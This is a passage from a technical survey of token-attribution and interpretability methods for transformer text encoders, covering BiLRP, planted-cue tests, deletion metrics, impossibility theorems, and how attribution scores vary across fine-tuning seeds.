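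In the MPNet model that Möller and colleagues studied, scores for the layer-9 vectors were off by only about 0.005 with 50 points. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points, and 2,500 were not enough for earlier layers. In a RoBERTa model of the same depth, the error for the input tokens fell to about 0.01 with 2,500 points. Because later layers need fewer points, Möller and colleagues often explain an intermediate layer instead of the input. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) object that the choice of layer is arbitrary.

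The objection is serious because the choice of layer can change the sign of a score. When one sentence contained "poorly", which reversed the meaning, the word lowered the similarity according to the scores for layers 7 and 11, but not according to those for the final layer. By the final layer, the effect of "poorly" has presumably spread to the vectors of the other words. Across 1,000 test pairs, 38% of the scores for layer 11 were negative, compared with about 5% for the final layer.

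At the final layer, the table of token-pair scores takes almost no extra computation. With average pooling and a plain dot product, the similarity is the average of the dot products between all pairs of final token vectors, so these products satisfy completeness exactly. But Opitz and colleagues warn that matching final vectors is not the same as matching input tokens, since each vector already contains information from the whole text.

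### BiLRP and integrated Jacobians

BiLRP is the version of LRP for pairs. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it for images, and Vasileiou and Eberle adapted it to text encoders. It runs LRP once for each number in the vector of a text $x$, does the same for the other text $x'$, and multiplies the results:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(e_k, x)_i \;\text{LRP}(e_k, x')_j$$

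Replacing LRP in this formula with gradient times input gives a simpler method, Hessian times product, and replacing it with integrated gradients gives the scores of Möller and colleagues. These two methods and BiLRP therefore differ only in how they divide each number in a text's vector among its tokens, and each has the strengths and weaknesses of the single-text method it uses. Hessian times product can miss a contribution where the network's output is flat, and it did worse than BiLRP in tests by Vasileiou and Eberle.

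| | Integrated Jacobians, exact | Integrated Jacobians, approximate | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | Must have a zero vector | Any, but its terms remain | None |
| Further training of the model | Yes | No | No |
| Scores add up to the similarity | Yes, with enough points | Only roughly | Except for constant terms |
| Effect of words on attention patterns | Included | Included | Left out |
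| Points on a path | 50 to over 2,500 | Many | None |

BiLRP looks more practical than integrated Jacobians for comparing checkpoints, because it requires no changes to either model and no reference text whose vector might change during fine-tuning. However, if fine-tuning mainly changed which tokens the heads attend to, BiLRP would use the new attention patterns at the second checkpoint without scoring words for their role in producing them. Integrated Jacobians include that effect but take many times as much computation.

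## Testing token scores against a known answer

Attribution methods can give the same token opposite scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using a BERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2. In one film review, one method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. No one can tell which method is right, because no one knows how much the classifier relies on "eastwood".

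Researchers can test token scores by fine-tuning a model so that they know in advance which token it relies on. They can also delete the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the prediction changes.

### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues add new tokens to the vocabulary, such as #0 and #1. They pick training texts at random, insert one of the tokens at a random position, and set the label to match the token. For example, "The plot is thin but the #0 acting is superb" gets the label "negative" regardless of the rest of the review. They add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger, and fine-tune a model on the mixture.

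Two checks confirm that the model relies on the cue. When every test text contained a cue, the BERT models trained on mixed data averaged 99.91% accuracy. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label. On ordinary texts, the accuracy of the models trained on mixed data fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

The base checkpoint has never been trained on #0 or #1, so any reliance on them must come from fine-tuning.

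There were three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** #0 or #1 determines the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token cues imitate patterns in real data. BERT models trained on film reviews can learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone means little. To keep single tokens from revealing the label, Bastings and colleagues also inserted each token on its own into some ordinary texts without changing their labels.

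The tests used BERT-base and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The data were SST-2, the much longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For a single-token cue, precision is the share of texts in which the cue ranks first. For a two-token cue, it is the average share of the cue's tokens that rank in the top two, so a method that always places exactly one of the two tokens there scores 0.5.

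The table shows the precision for BERT. Each cell has three numbers, for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. LIME is a version of the regression on random token removals described earlier. In every row, the output being explained is a logit.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
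| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.58 / 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
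| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |

The simplest method, taking the norm of a token's gradient, did best and found almost every cue. It uses no baseline and does not multiply the gradient by the input.

### How small choices reversed the ranking

The first and last rows of the table use the same 768 gradient numbers for each token. Taking their norm gives nearly perfect precision, and taking their mean gives about 0.4.

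With the single-token cue on SST-2, the mean ranked the cue first in 41% of texts, but the cue's average rank was 12. Its average rank in the other texts must therefore have been about 20, which is near the bottom because SST-2 texts average 20 tokens. So the cue usually got an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign.

BERT's design offers a likely explanation. Before the first layer, the normalisation step subtracts the average of a vector's 768 numbers. Adding the same amount to all of them therefore has no effect on the output, which means that for any token

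$$\sum_{j=1}^{768} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = 0$$

where the $x_j$ are the numbers in the token's vector before normalisation. The mean gradient at that point is exactly zero for every token, so any ranking based on it comes from rounding errors. These errors are probably largest where the gradients are largest, which would put the cue at one end of the ranking or the other.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. Normalisation may also explain this result, because it can cancel the scaling along the path, so that each step ranks the tokens in the same order.

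The best baseline also depended on the data. For the single-token cue, padding was better than masks on SST-2 (0.79 against 0.71) but much worse on IMDB (0.28 against 0.99). With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced the precision of integrated gradients on the single-token toxicity cue from 0.70 to 0.28.

On the LSTM, the methods ranked in nearly the opposite order. Gradient times input found the single-token cue every time on all three datasets, while the gradient norm scored only about 0.5 on the two-token cues. A method could also do well on an easy cue and poorly on a harder one. On IMDB, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue depended on a second token.

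All these figures come from one checkpoint and one run per setting, so they don't show how much precision varies between seeds. Some methods are also random themselves. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that LIME's explanation of an image classifier changed when they reran LIME with a different seed, and that accuracy averaged over a dataset can hide such changes. A method could therefore have stable average precision and still explain a particular review differently each time.

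The test also favours the gradient norm in one respect. The cue always supports the class that the model predicts, so ignoring direction does not hurt the norm's results.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that results from models trained on altered data don't carry over to other models and datasets. This is a good reason not to choose a method just because it finds planted cues. But a method that can't find a token that determines the label by itself should not be trusted to rank ordinary words, especially when the failure comes from the architecture, as with the mean gradient.

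### Deleting the highest-scoring tokens

Deletion tests need no planted cue, so they work on ordinary texts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use two of them. Write $m(x)$ for the probability of the class that the model predicts for text $x$, and $r$ for the tokens that a method scores highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

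Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability falls without the selected tokens, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those tokens remain, so a low value is good.

Suppose a model gives the example review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two methods each select one token.

| Selected token | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
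|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "acting" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The first method does better on both tests. DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Random rankings serve as a baseline, since deleting any large part of a text may change the prediction. On film reviews, using a model that combines BERT with an LSTM, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the words that people had highlighted as evidence, and LIME agreed less well than either attention or gradients, so the most plausible explanations here were not the most faithful.

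LIME's lead comes partly from the design of the test. LIME scores tokens by removing them and running the model again, and the test uses the same procedure to evaluate the scores. A good result shows that LIME predicts the effect of deletion, but a researcher who wants to know something else about the model may need a different method.

### The out-of-distribution objection

A review with half its tokens missing is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the texts used for fine-tuning. Many researchers have worried that the model's response to such an input is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text. They usually argue that the prediction may change because the text looks strange rather than because it has lost information.

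In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument too weak. They point out that, for a given trained model, removing the tokens undoubtedly caused the change. If its training had included texts with missing tokens, it would be a different model.

Their own objection is that the scores can depend on factors unrelated to the training data. They imagine a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, which never occurred during fine-tuning, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random seed. Suppose two such models both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The word's score is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in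 the second, even though both learned the same thing about "superb". Readers expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

The way tokens are removed affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or stopped the model from attending to the removed positions. When they used zero vectors instead, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was up to 10.45 points lower than with mask tokens. Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the predictions often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. These differences must come mostly from the replacements, because the methods were compared with the same proportion of tokens missing.

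### Fine-tuning with masked inputs

Fine-tuning on masked texts can help if the problem is that they are unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but most of its tokens removed. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens. It also almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing tokens.

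Madsen and colleagues use a broader range of masking. In each batch, they leave half of the texts intact and mask a random 0% to 100% of the tokens in each of the others. They tested this on RoBERTa with 16 datasets and five seeds. Performance on ordinary text did not fall, but training took up to about twice as many passes over the data.

They also tested whether masked texts were still unusual for the model. For each masked text, they compared the model's internal vectors with those it produced on validation texts masked at random. Many masked datasets failed this statistical test after ordinary fine-tuning, but nearly all passed after masked fine-tuning. Passing means only that the test found no sign of a problem, which doesn't prove that a text is familiar to the model.

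To score a method, Madsen and colleagues mask the highest-scoring tokens, say 10% of them, then recompute the scores, mask the next 10%, and continue until nothing is left. Recomputing matters because a word can become more important once another word with the same role is gone. They then plot performance against the share of tokens masked and measure how far the curve lies below the one for random masking. On SST-2, the areas between the curves were as follows (in percent, higher is better):

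| Method | With signs | Ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | n/a | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 |

The gradient norm found almost every planted cue in BERT, but here it does much worse than signed integrated gradients. Most of that gap disappears when integrated gradients are reduced to their absolute values. Signed scores can pick out only the words that support the correct class, so masking those words can flip the model's prediction. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a researcher needs to know which class a word supports. The two experiments also used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

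### Whether masked fine-tuning changes the model being explained

Masked fine-tuning produces different weights from ordinary fine-tuning, so it does change the model. The question is whether this matters.

Madsen and colleagues propose using the masked model itself for the task, so that the model being tested is also the one in use. This may suit someone who has yet to train a classifier. It is better than an older approach that deletes the highest-scoring tokens from the training data and trains a new model, because that approach measures a model that nobody will use.

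Masked fine-tuning is a serious problem for someone who wants to explain an existing checkpoint, because the new model may rely on different words even if it is equally accurate. For example, a model trained to classify "The plot is thin but the acting is [masked]" may learn to use "but" more than it otherwise would. Madsen and colleagues could not check whether masked fine-tuning made explanations more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning did, because their test isn't valid when masked texts are unlike those the model was trained on.

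Hase and colleagues found that training with missing tokens can change which method scores best. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, they compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Anchors had the better sufficiency score in ordinary models (11.93 against 20.00 percentage points, where lower is better), but LIME did better in models trained with missing tokens (27.08 against 30.96). The ranking may have changed because the two kinds of model respond differently to missing tokens, because they use different words, or both.

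A token's deletion score could change between the base checkpoint and a fine-tuned one just because the model responds differently to masks. BERT's pre-training includes some masked tokens, ordinary fine-tuning usually includes none, and masked fine-tuning includes many. One check would be to fine-tune the same base checkpoint both ways and compare the two models using a method that needs no masks, such as the gradient norm on complete texts. Similar scores would suggest that masked fine-tuning hadn't greatly changed which words the model uses.

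### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Another way to test a method is to ask what a user could learn from its scores even if they were computed perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. As before, complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear has a narrower meaning here, which is that if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone.

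Three functions of one input illustrate the problem. Take $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated gradient | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| $\min(1, x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $1.5 - \lvert x - 1.5 \rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is 1 in every case, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Completeness requires this score because each function has only one input. A user who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether a small increase in $x$ will raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

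The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to distinguish between two ways in which the output might respond when a feature changes by up to $\delta$, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first response, that the user identifies it correctly. Sensitivity is the same for the second response. For any rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

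$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that respond in either way within this range and vary freely outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can then choose the model's behavior outside the range to give the feature any score. Networks built from piecewise linear functions can meet the second assumption exactly. BERT uses smooth functions and can only approximate piecewise linear ones, but this difference is unlikely to make the scores reliable.

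The theorem shows that two common readings of a score don't always hold. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero score doesn't guarantee that the output ignores the feature. The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores may still be useful for some trained models. For example, integrated gradients with a mask baseline found 99% of the single-token cues in IMDB. Because the theorem rules out a general guarantee, such success has to be shown by experiment for each model.

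Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. They checked how well the scores predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the trained models may have been simpler, but no method did well on images.

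The theorem applies to questions about small changes in a token's embedding, because embeddings can vary continuously. Most people instead want to know what happens if a word such as "superb" is missing or replaced with "wooden", and they can find out by changing the text and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many runs when features are continuous. In one of their examples with ten features, a reliable answer takes about 20,000 runs. Trying 50 replacements for one word takes only 50, although a few of the resulting texts may be odd enough that the out-of-distribution objection applies again.

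A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), claims that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Benchmarks for a model's parts

Researchers can also use known answers to test methods that score attention heads and other components. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of finding a circuit, the part of a network that performs a task. It uses four decoders, from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and four tasks, including arithmetic and the two-names task described earlier.

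To test a circuit, they replace everything outside it with values from a different prompt and measure a logit difference $m$. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. If the logit difference is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for nothing, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

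A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. The benchmark therefore reports two measures, each covering circuits of many sizes. The first improves as faithfulness rises, which makes it useful for finding the parts of the model that help with the task. The second improves as faithfulness gets closer to 1, so it is better for explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

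The methods that did best at finding circuits were those that use gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, as attribution patching does, and those that learn which components to keep, much like the learned gates described earlier. The benchmark separately tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept. A method trained on labelled examples did best on this test. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of breaking down a network's internal vectors, but the features they found were no better than individual neurons.

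Most of these tests have no known answer, because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to perform the two-names task with a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether a method ranks the connections in that circuit above the others. The chosen circuit tests scores for a model's parts in the same way that a planted cue tests scores for tokens.

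*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well for finding circuits. The filtering result suggests that it is worth checking whether a head's effect is consistent before treating the head as part of an explanation.

These benchmarks rank components in decoders, so they don't show which token attribution method to use on an encoder. Planting a cue in BERT determines which token the classifier relies on, but it doesn't provide a known answer for the heads, because many different sets of heads could carry the information from that token to the classification token.

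## How much the scores vary between repeated fine-tuning runs

Suppose a team fine-tunes the film-review classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. Both models reach about the same accuracy, but "superb" may score highest in one and "acting" in the other. The seed has nothing to do with sentiment, so if the scores differ a lot between the two runs, a difference in scores between the base checkpoint and one fine-tuned checkpoint may be largely due to chance.

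Importance scores also vary between training runs in older kinds of models. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional networks and LSTMs with ten seeds each. On average, 40–60% of the units that counted as most important differed between seeds.

### Overlap between two seeds

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller "distilled" version of each. They used four datasets: SST-2, IMDB, financial headlines, and biographies labelled by profession. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two models that differed only in the starting weights of the classifier layers. They then took the 25% of tokens with the highest scores in each model, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the overlap:

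$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For one SST-2 sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", both models predicted "positive", but their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common, an overlap of 20% (two of ten distinct tokens).

This measure gives lower numbers than a reader might expect. If two sets of equal size share 72% of their tokens, their overlap is 56%. Two sets that each contain a random quarter of the tokens overlap by about 14%.

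Zafar and colleagues also compared each model with a copy whose trained classifier layers they had replaced with random ones. The table gives the average overlap over all 16 combinations. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Two seeds | Trained and random classifier layers | Combinations in which the two overlaps were within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
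| Gradient, norm | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad, norm | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

Models fine-tuned with the two seeds made the same prediction on 88–98% of texts. The comparison between seeds covers only those texts, so the scores differed even where the predictions matched. The overlap between seeds also depended heavily on the encoder. For integrated gradients, it averaged 74% for DistilBERT and 40% for RoBERTa.

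Randomizing the classifier layers left the tokens selected by gradient norm much the same. On average, it changed the selection no more than a new seed did, even though it ruined the model, as the last two columns show. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

Zafar and colleagues' "untrained" model kept the trained model's encoder. Its token vectors were therefore the same, and only the classifier layers that read them had changed. With two classes, 21% accuracy means that the random layers mostly swapped the labels, so they were still using the sentiment information in those vectors. Because the gradient norm ignores direction, such a swap would barely change it. The result shows that the gradient norm depends mainly on the encoder, but not that training has no effect on it. SHAP was much more sensitive to the classifier layers.

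The experiment also provides little evidence about full fine-tuning. Zafar and colleagues trained at most the last two layers of each encoder and used the same order of training texts for both seeds. The scores could vary more if every weight were trained and the order also changed between runs.

Some of the variation in SHAP scores comes from SHAP itself, because it estimates Shapley values by removing tokens at random. In a follow-up, *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP ten times on the same model and texts, both for tokens and for whole sentences. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the median overlap between runs was 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens. Overlap cannot exceed 100%, so the median for tokens was at most 33%.

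Sentence scores were also more stable between seeds than token scores in eight of twelve combinations of encoder and dataset. On Wikipedia articles, token scores were more stable for all four encoders. The comparison favors sentence scores, since a text has far fewer sentences than tokens and two rankings of sentences are therefore more likely to agree by chance.

### Two hundred runs of the same training

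Comparing two seeds gives only one difference, which may be unusually large or small. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, to separate opinion pieces from news reports. They used 200 seeds, each of which changed the starting weights of the classifier layer, the order of the texts and the dropout.

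Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% across the 200 models. Bogaert and colleagues scored the tokens of two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The correlation between scores from different seeds was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. At 0.15, the scores from one run account for only about 2% of the variation in the scores from another. Keeping only the 50 most accurate models raised the correlations slightly, to 0.18 and 0.47, but the confidence intervals overlapped those for all 200.

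In one article, for example, the high scores from two seeds were mainly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. With a third seed, they were on words for political actors, such as "parties" and "government". A journalist who saw only the third set of scores might conclude that the model recognizes news by its subject, although the other two sets suggest that it uses style.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, asked when the scores are stable. They again fine-tuned 200 models per setting and used LRP, with RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. They kept models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and texts on which all those models agreed. Their stability metric compares each run with the average of the others. With $e_k$ for the token scores from run $k$ and $\bar{e}_{-k}$ for the average scores of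 the other $m-1$ runs,

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \text{corr}\big(e_k,\, \bar{e}_{-k}\big)$$

This number is higher than the correlation between two single runs, because averaging removes much of the random variation. If every pair of runs has the same correlation $\rho$ and all runs have equal variance, the stability is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (m-2)\rho}{m-1}}} \approx \sqrt{\rho} \quad \text{for large } m$$

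With 100 runs, pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 correspond to stabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62. A stability of 0.7 means that two runs correlate at only about 0.5. The pairwise correlation, which is the lower figure, is the relevant one for comparing two checkpoints.

In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", which determined the class. All models reached 100% accuracy. The scores were almost perfectly stable, and only the name scored highly. Shuffling each sentence's words in both training and testing lowered the stability slightly but significantly for nearly every text.

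Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still reach perfect accuracy, but the second class now differed from the first only in the absence of "John". Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. LRP can score only words that are in the text, so it cannot show that a missing word decided the outcome. The scores were still not completely random, since words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word tended to score a little higher.

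Real classes can have the same problem. If a film review counts as negative because it contains no praise, there is no right token to highlight. In a set of press articles labelled as news or opinion, the scores were also more stable for one class than for the other.

The largest differences in stability were between tasks. Loncour and colleagues compared the press articles with abstracts from astrophysics and number theory. Models classified the abstracts with 99.8% accuracy and the articles with about 96%. They attribute the difference in stability to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, which is plausible because a word like "galaxy" is enough to classify an abstract. But the abstracts were also shorter and in English, and the models were different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of vocabulary.

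### A milder result for sentiment

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found much better agreement. They fine-tuned BERT twice, with different initializations, on each of four sentiment datasets and correlated the token scores from the two runs. The correlations were 0.81–0.91 for gradients and 0.79–0.89 for LRP. The lowest was 0.73, for a method that follows only the attention weights. Agreement was better on short texts than on long reviews. Wu and Ong concluded that the initialization has only a limited effect on the scores.

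LRP scores correlate at 0.89 in one study and 0.15 in another, and the tasks probably explain part of the gap. Sentiment often depends on a few strong words, much as the simplest task of Loncour and colleagues depends on a name, whereas no single word identifies a text as a news report. Wu and Ong also removed the signs from the scores, so a word that supported opposite classes in the two runs could still count as agreement. They had only one pair of runs per dataset, while Bogaert and colleagues had 200 runs but reported correlations for only two texts.

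The choice of measure matters as well. Suppose that two runs give the eight tokens of a text these scores:

| Run | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Tokens 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 each |

The correlation is 0.99 because one token dominates both runs. Each run's top 25% consists of two tokens, and the runs share one token out of three distinct ones, so the overlap is 33%. The same pair of models can therefore have a correlation near 0.9 and an overlap near 60%. The correlation gives a better picture when a review has one decisive adjective, but the overlap is more informative for the lists of "the most important words" that many tools show their users.

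### Whether the same heads survive

The fine-tuning seed also affects head importance. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* fine-tuned BERT-base with five seeds on each of nine GLUE tasks. For each seed, it then removed the heads and feed-forward parts with the lowest gradient importance scores until performance fell to 90% of the full model's, and listed the heads that remained.

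It measured the agreement between the lists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical lists:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa, $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, measures agreement between runs beyond chance, where $P_o$ is how often two runs agree about a head and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. When heads and feed-forward parts could both be removed, about half of the heads survived, which puts chance agreement at about 50%. At that level, two seeds agree about whether a given head survives only about 57–66% of the time.

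The variation in which heads survive pruning seems to arise because most heads had low and similar importance scores, so many could be removed with about equal success. If two heads score 0.101 and 0.099 and one has to be removed, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and change which one is removed. Removing a head then changes the scores of the rest. A list of the surviving heads exaggerates these small differences. It would be more useful to report each head's measured effect and its spread across seeds.

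A few heads survived pruning with every seed. Models reduced to these heads and the feed-forward parts that always survived kept about 10–26% of the weights on most tasks. Their performance fell by about 10 points on average. Some parts of BERT therefore matter for a task whatever the seed, but one run isn't enough to distinguish them from parts that survived by chance.

The same paper compared the surviving heads across tasks. MRPC, a paraphrase task, and QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, shared more than half of their surviving heads. MRPC had less in common with QQP, the other paraphrase task, than with MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An overlap of just over half is weak evidence of how similar or different two tasks are, because two runs on the same task with different seeds share only about 57–66% of their surviving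 heads if half of all heads survive.

### A faulty method, or models that reason differently

Blaming the method for differences in scores between runs assumes that models with the same predictions reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption, which does not always hold.

Let $a$ be 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for "wonderful". Suppose that every review in the data contains both words or neither. Two seeds might produce these logit differences:

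$$d_1 = 3a + b - 2, \qquad d_2 = a + 3b - 2$$

| Review contains | $d_1$ | $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2 | 2 |
| Neither word | −2 | −2 |
| Only "superb" | 1 | −1 |

The two models make the same predictions with the same confidence on every review in the data. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives "superb" a score of 3 and "wonderful" a score of 1 in the first model, and the reverse in the second. Both sets of scores are correct, because when "wonderful" is deleted from a review, the first model still predicts "positive" and the second does not.

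Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove a much stronger version. For almost any pattern of gradients, there is a model that assigns the same labels as a given classifier and has those gradients everywhere except close to the boundary between the classes. This is possible because the label depends only on the sign of the logit difference, so the rest of the function can vary. The theorem does not establish how often training produces such models. Black and colleagues did not test text encoders, but in their experiment on credit data, models of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

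There is also good evidence of faults in the methods. When SHAP gives different scores for one unchanged model, the model's reasoning cannot be the cause. In the class without "John", all the models presumably learned to look for the same name, but their scores still varied because LRP had to distribute them among words that did not matter. But LRP was almost perfectly stable when a single name decided the class, so a new seed does not generally make its scores unstable.

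Bogaert and colleagues suggest that token scores may be too simple a format for a model that uses many features at once. If so, simpler models should get more stable scores. This fits the results of Zafar and colleagues, who tested distilled encoders with half as many layers as the originals. The overlap for integrated gradients was 74% for DistilBERT compared with 53% for BERT, and 59% for distilled RoBERTa compared with 40% for RoBERTa. However, a smaller model might also have fewer ways to solve the task, which would make its reasoning more stable as well as its scores.

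Two checks can separate the explanations. Rerunning the method on the same checkpoint shows how much the scores vary when the model stays the same. If that variation is small, the researcher can edit texts on which the two models' scores differ and run both models on the edited versions. If "superb" has a high score for one model and a score near zero for the other, deleting it should change only the first model's output. If both outputs change equally, at least one of the scores is misleading about the effect of deletion.

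### How large a before-and-after difference must be

Whatever causes the variation, it sets a minimum for any claim about what fine-tuning changed. Take one token in one text, and let its score be $b$ before fine-tuning and $a$ afterwards. Both depend on a seed, because even the frozen base encoder needs a newly trained classifier layer. Write $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for the averages over many seeds, and $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ for the variances. If the seeds are independent, the average squared difference between a run before and a run after is

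$$\mathbb{E}\,(a-b)^2 = (\alpha-\beta)^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$$

Two runs of the same kind, $a$ and $a'$ or $b$ and $b'$, differ only because of their seeds:

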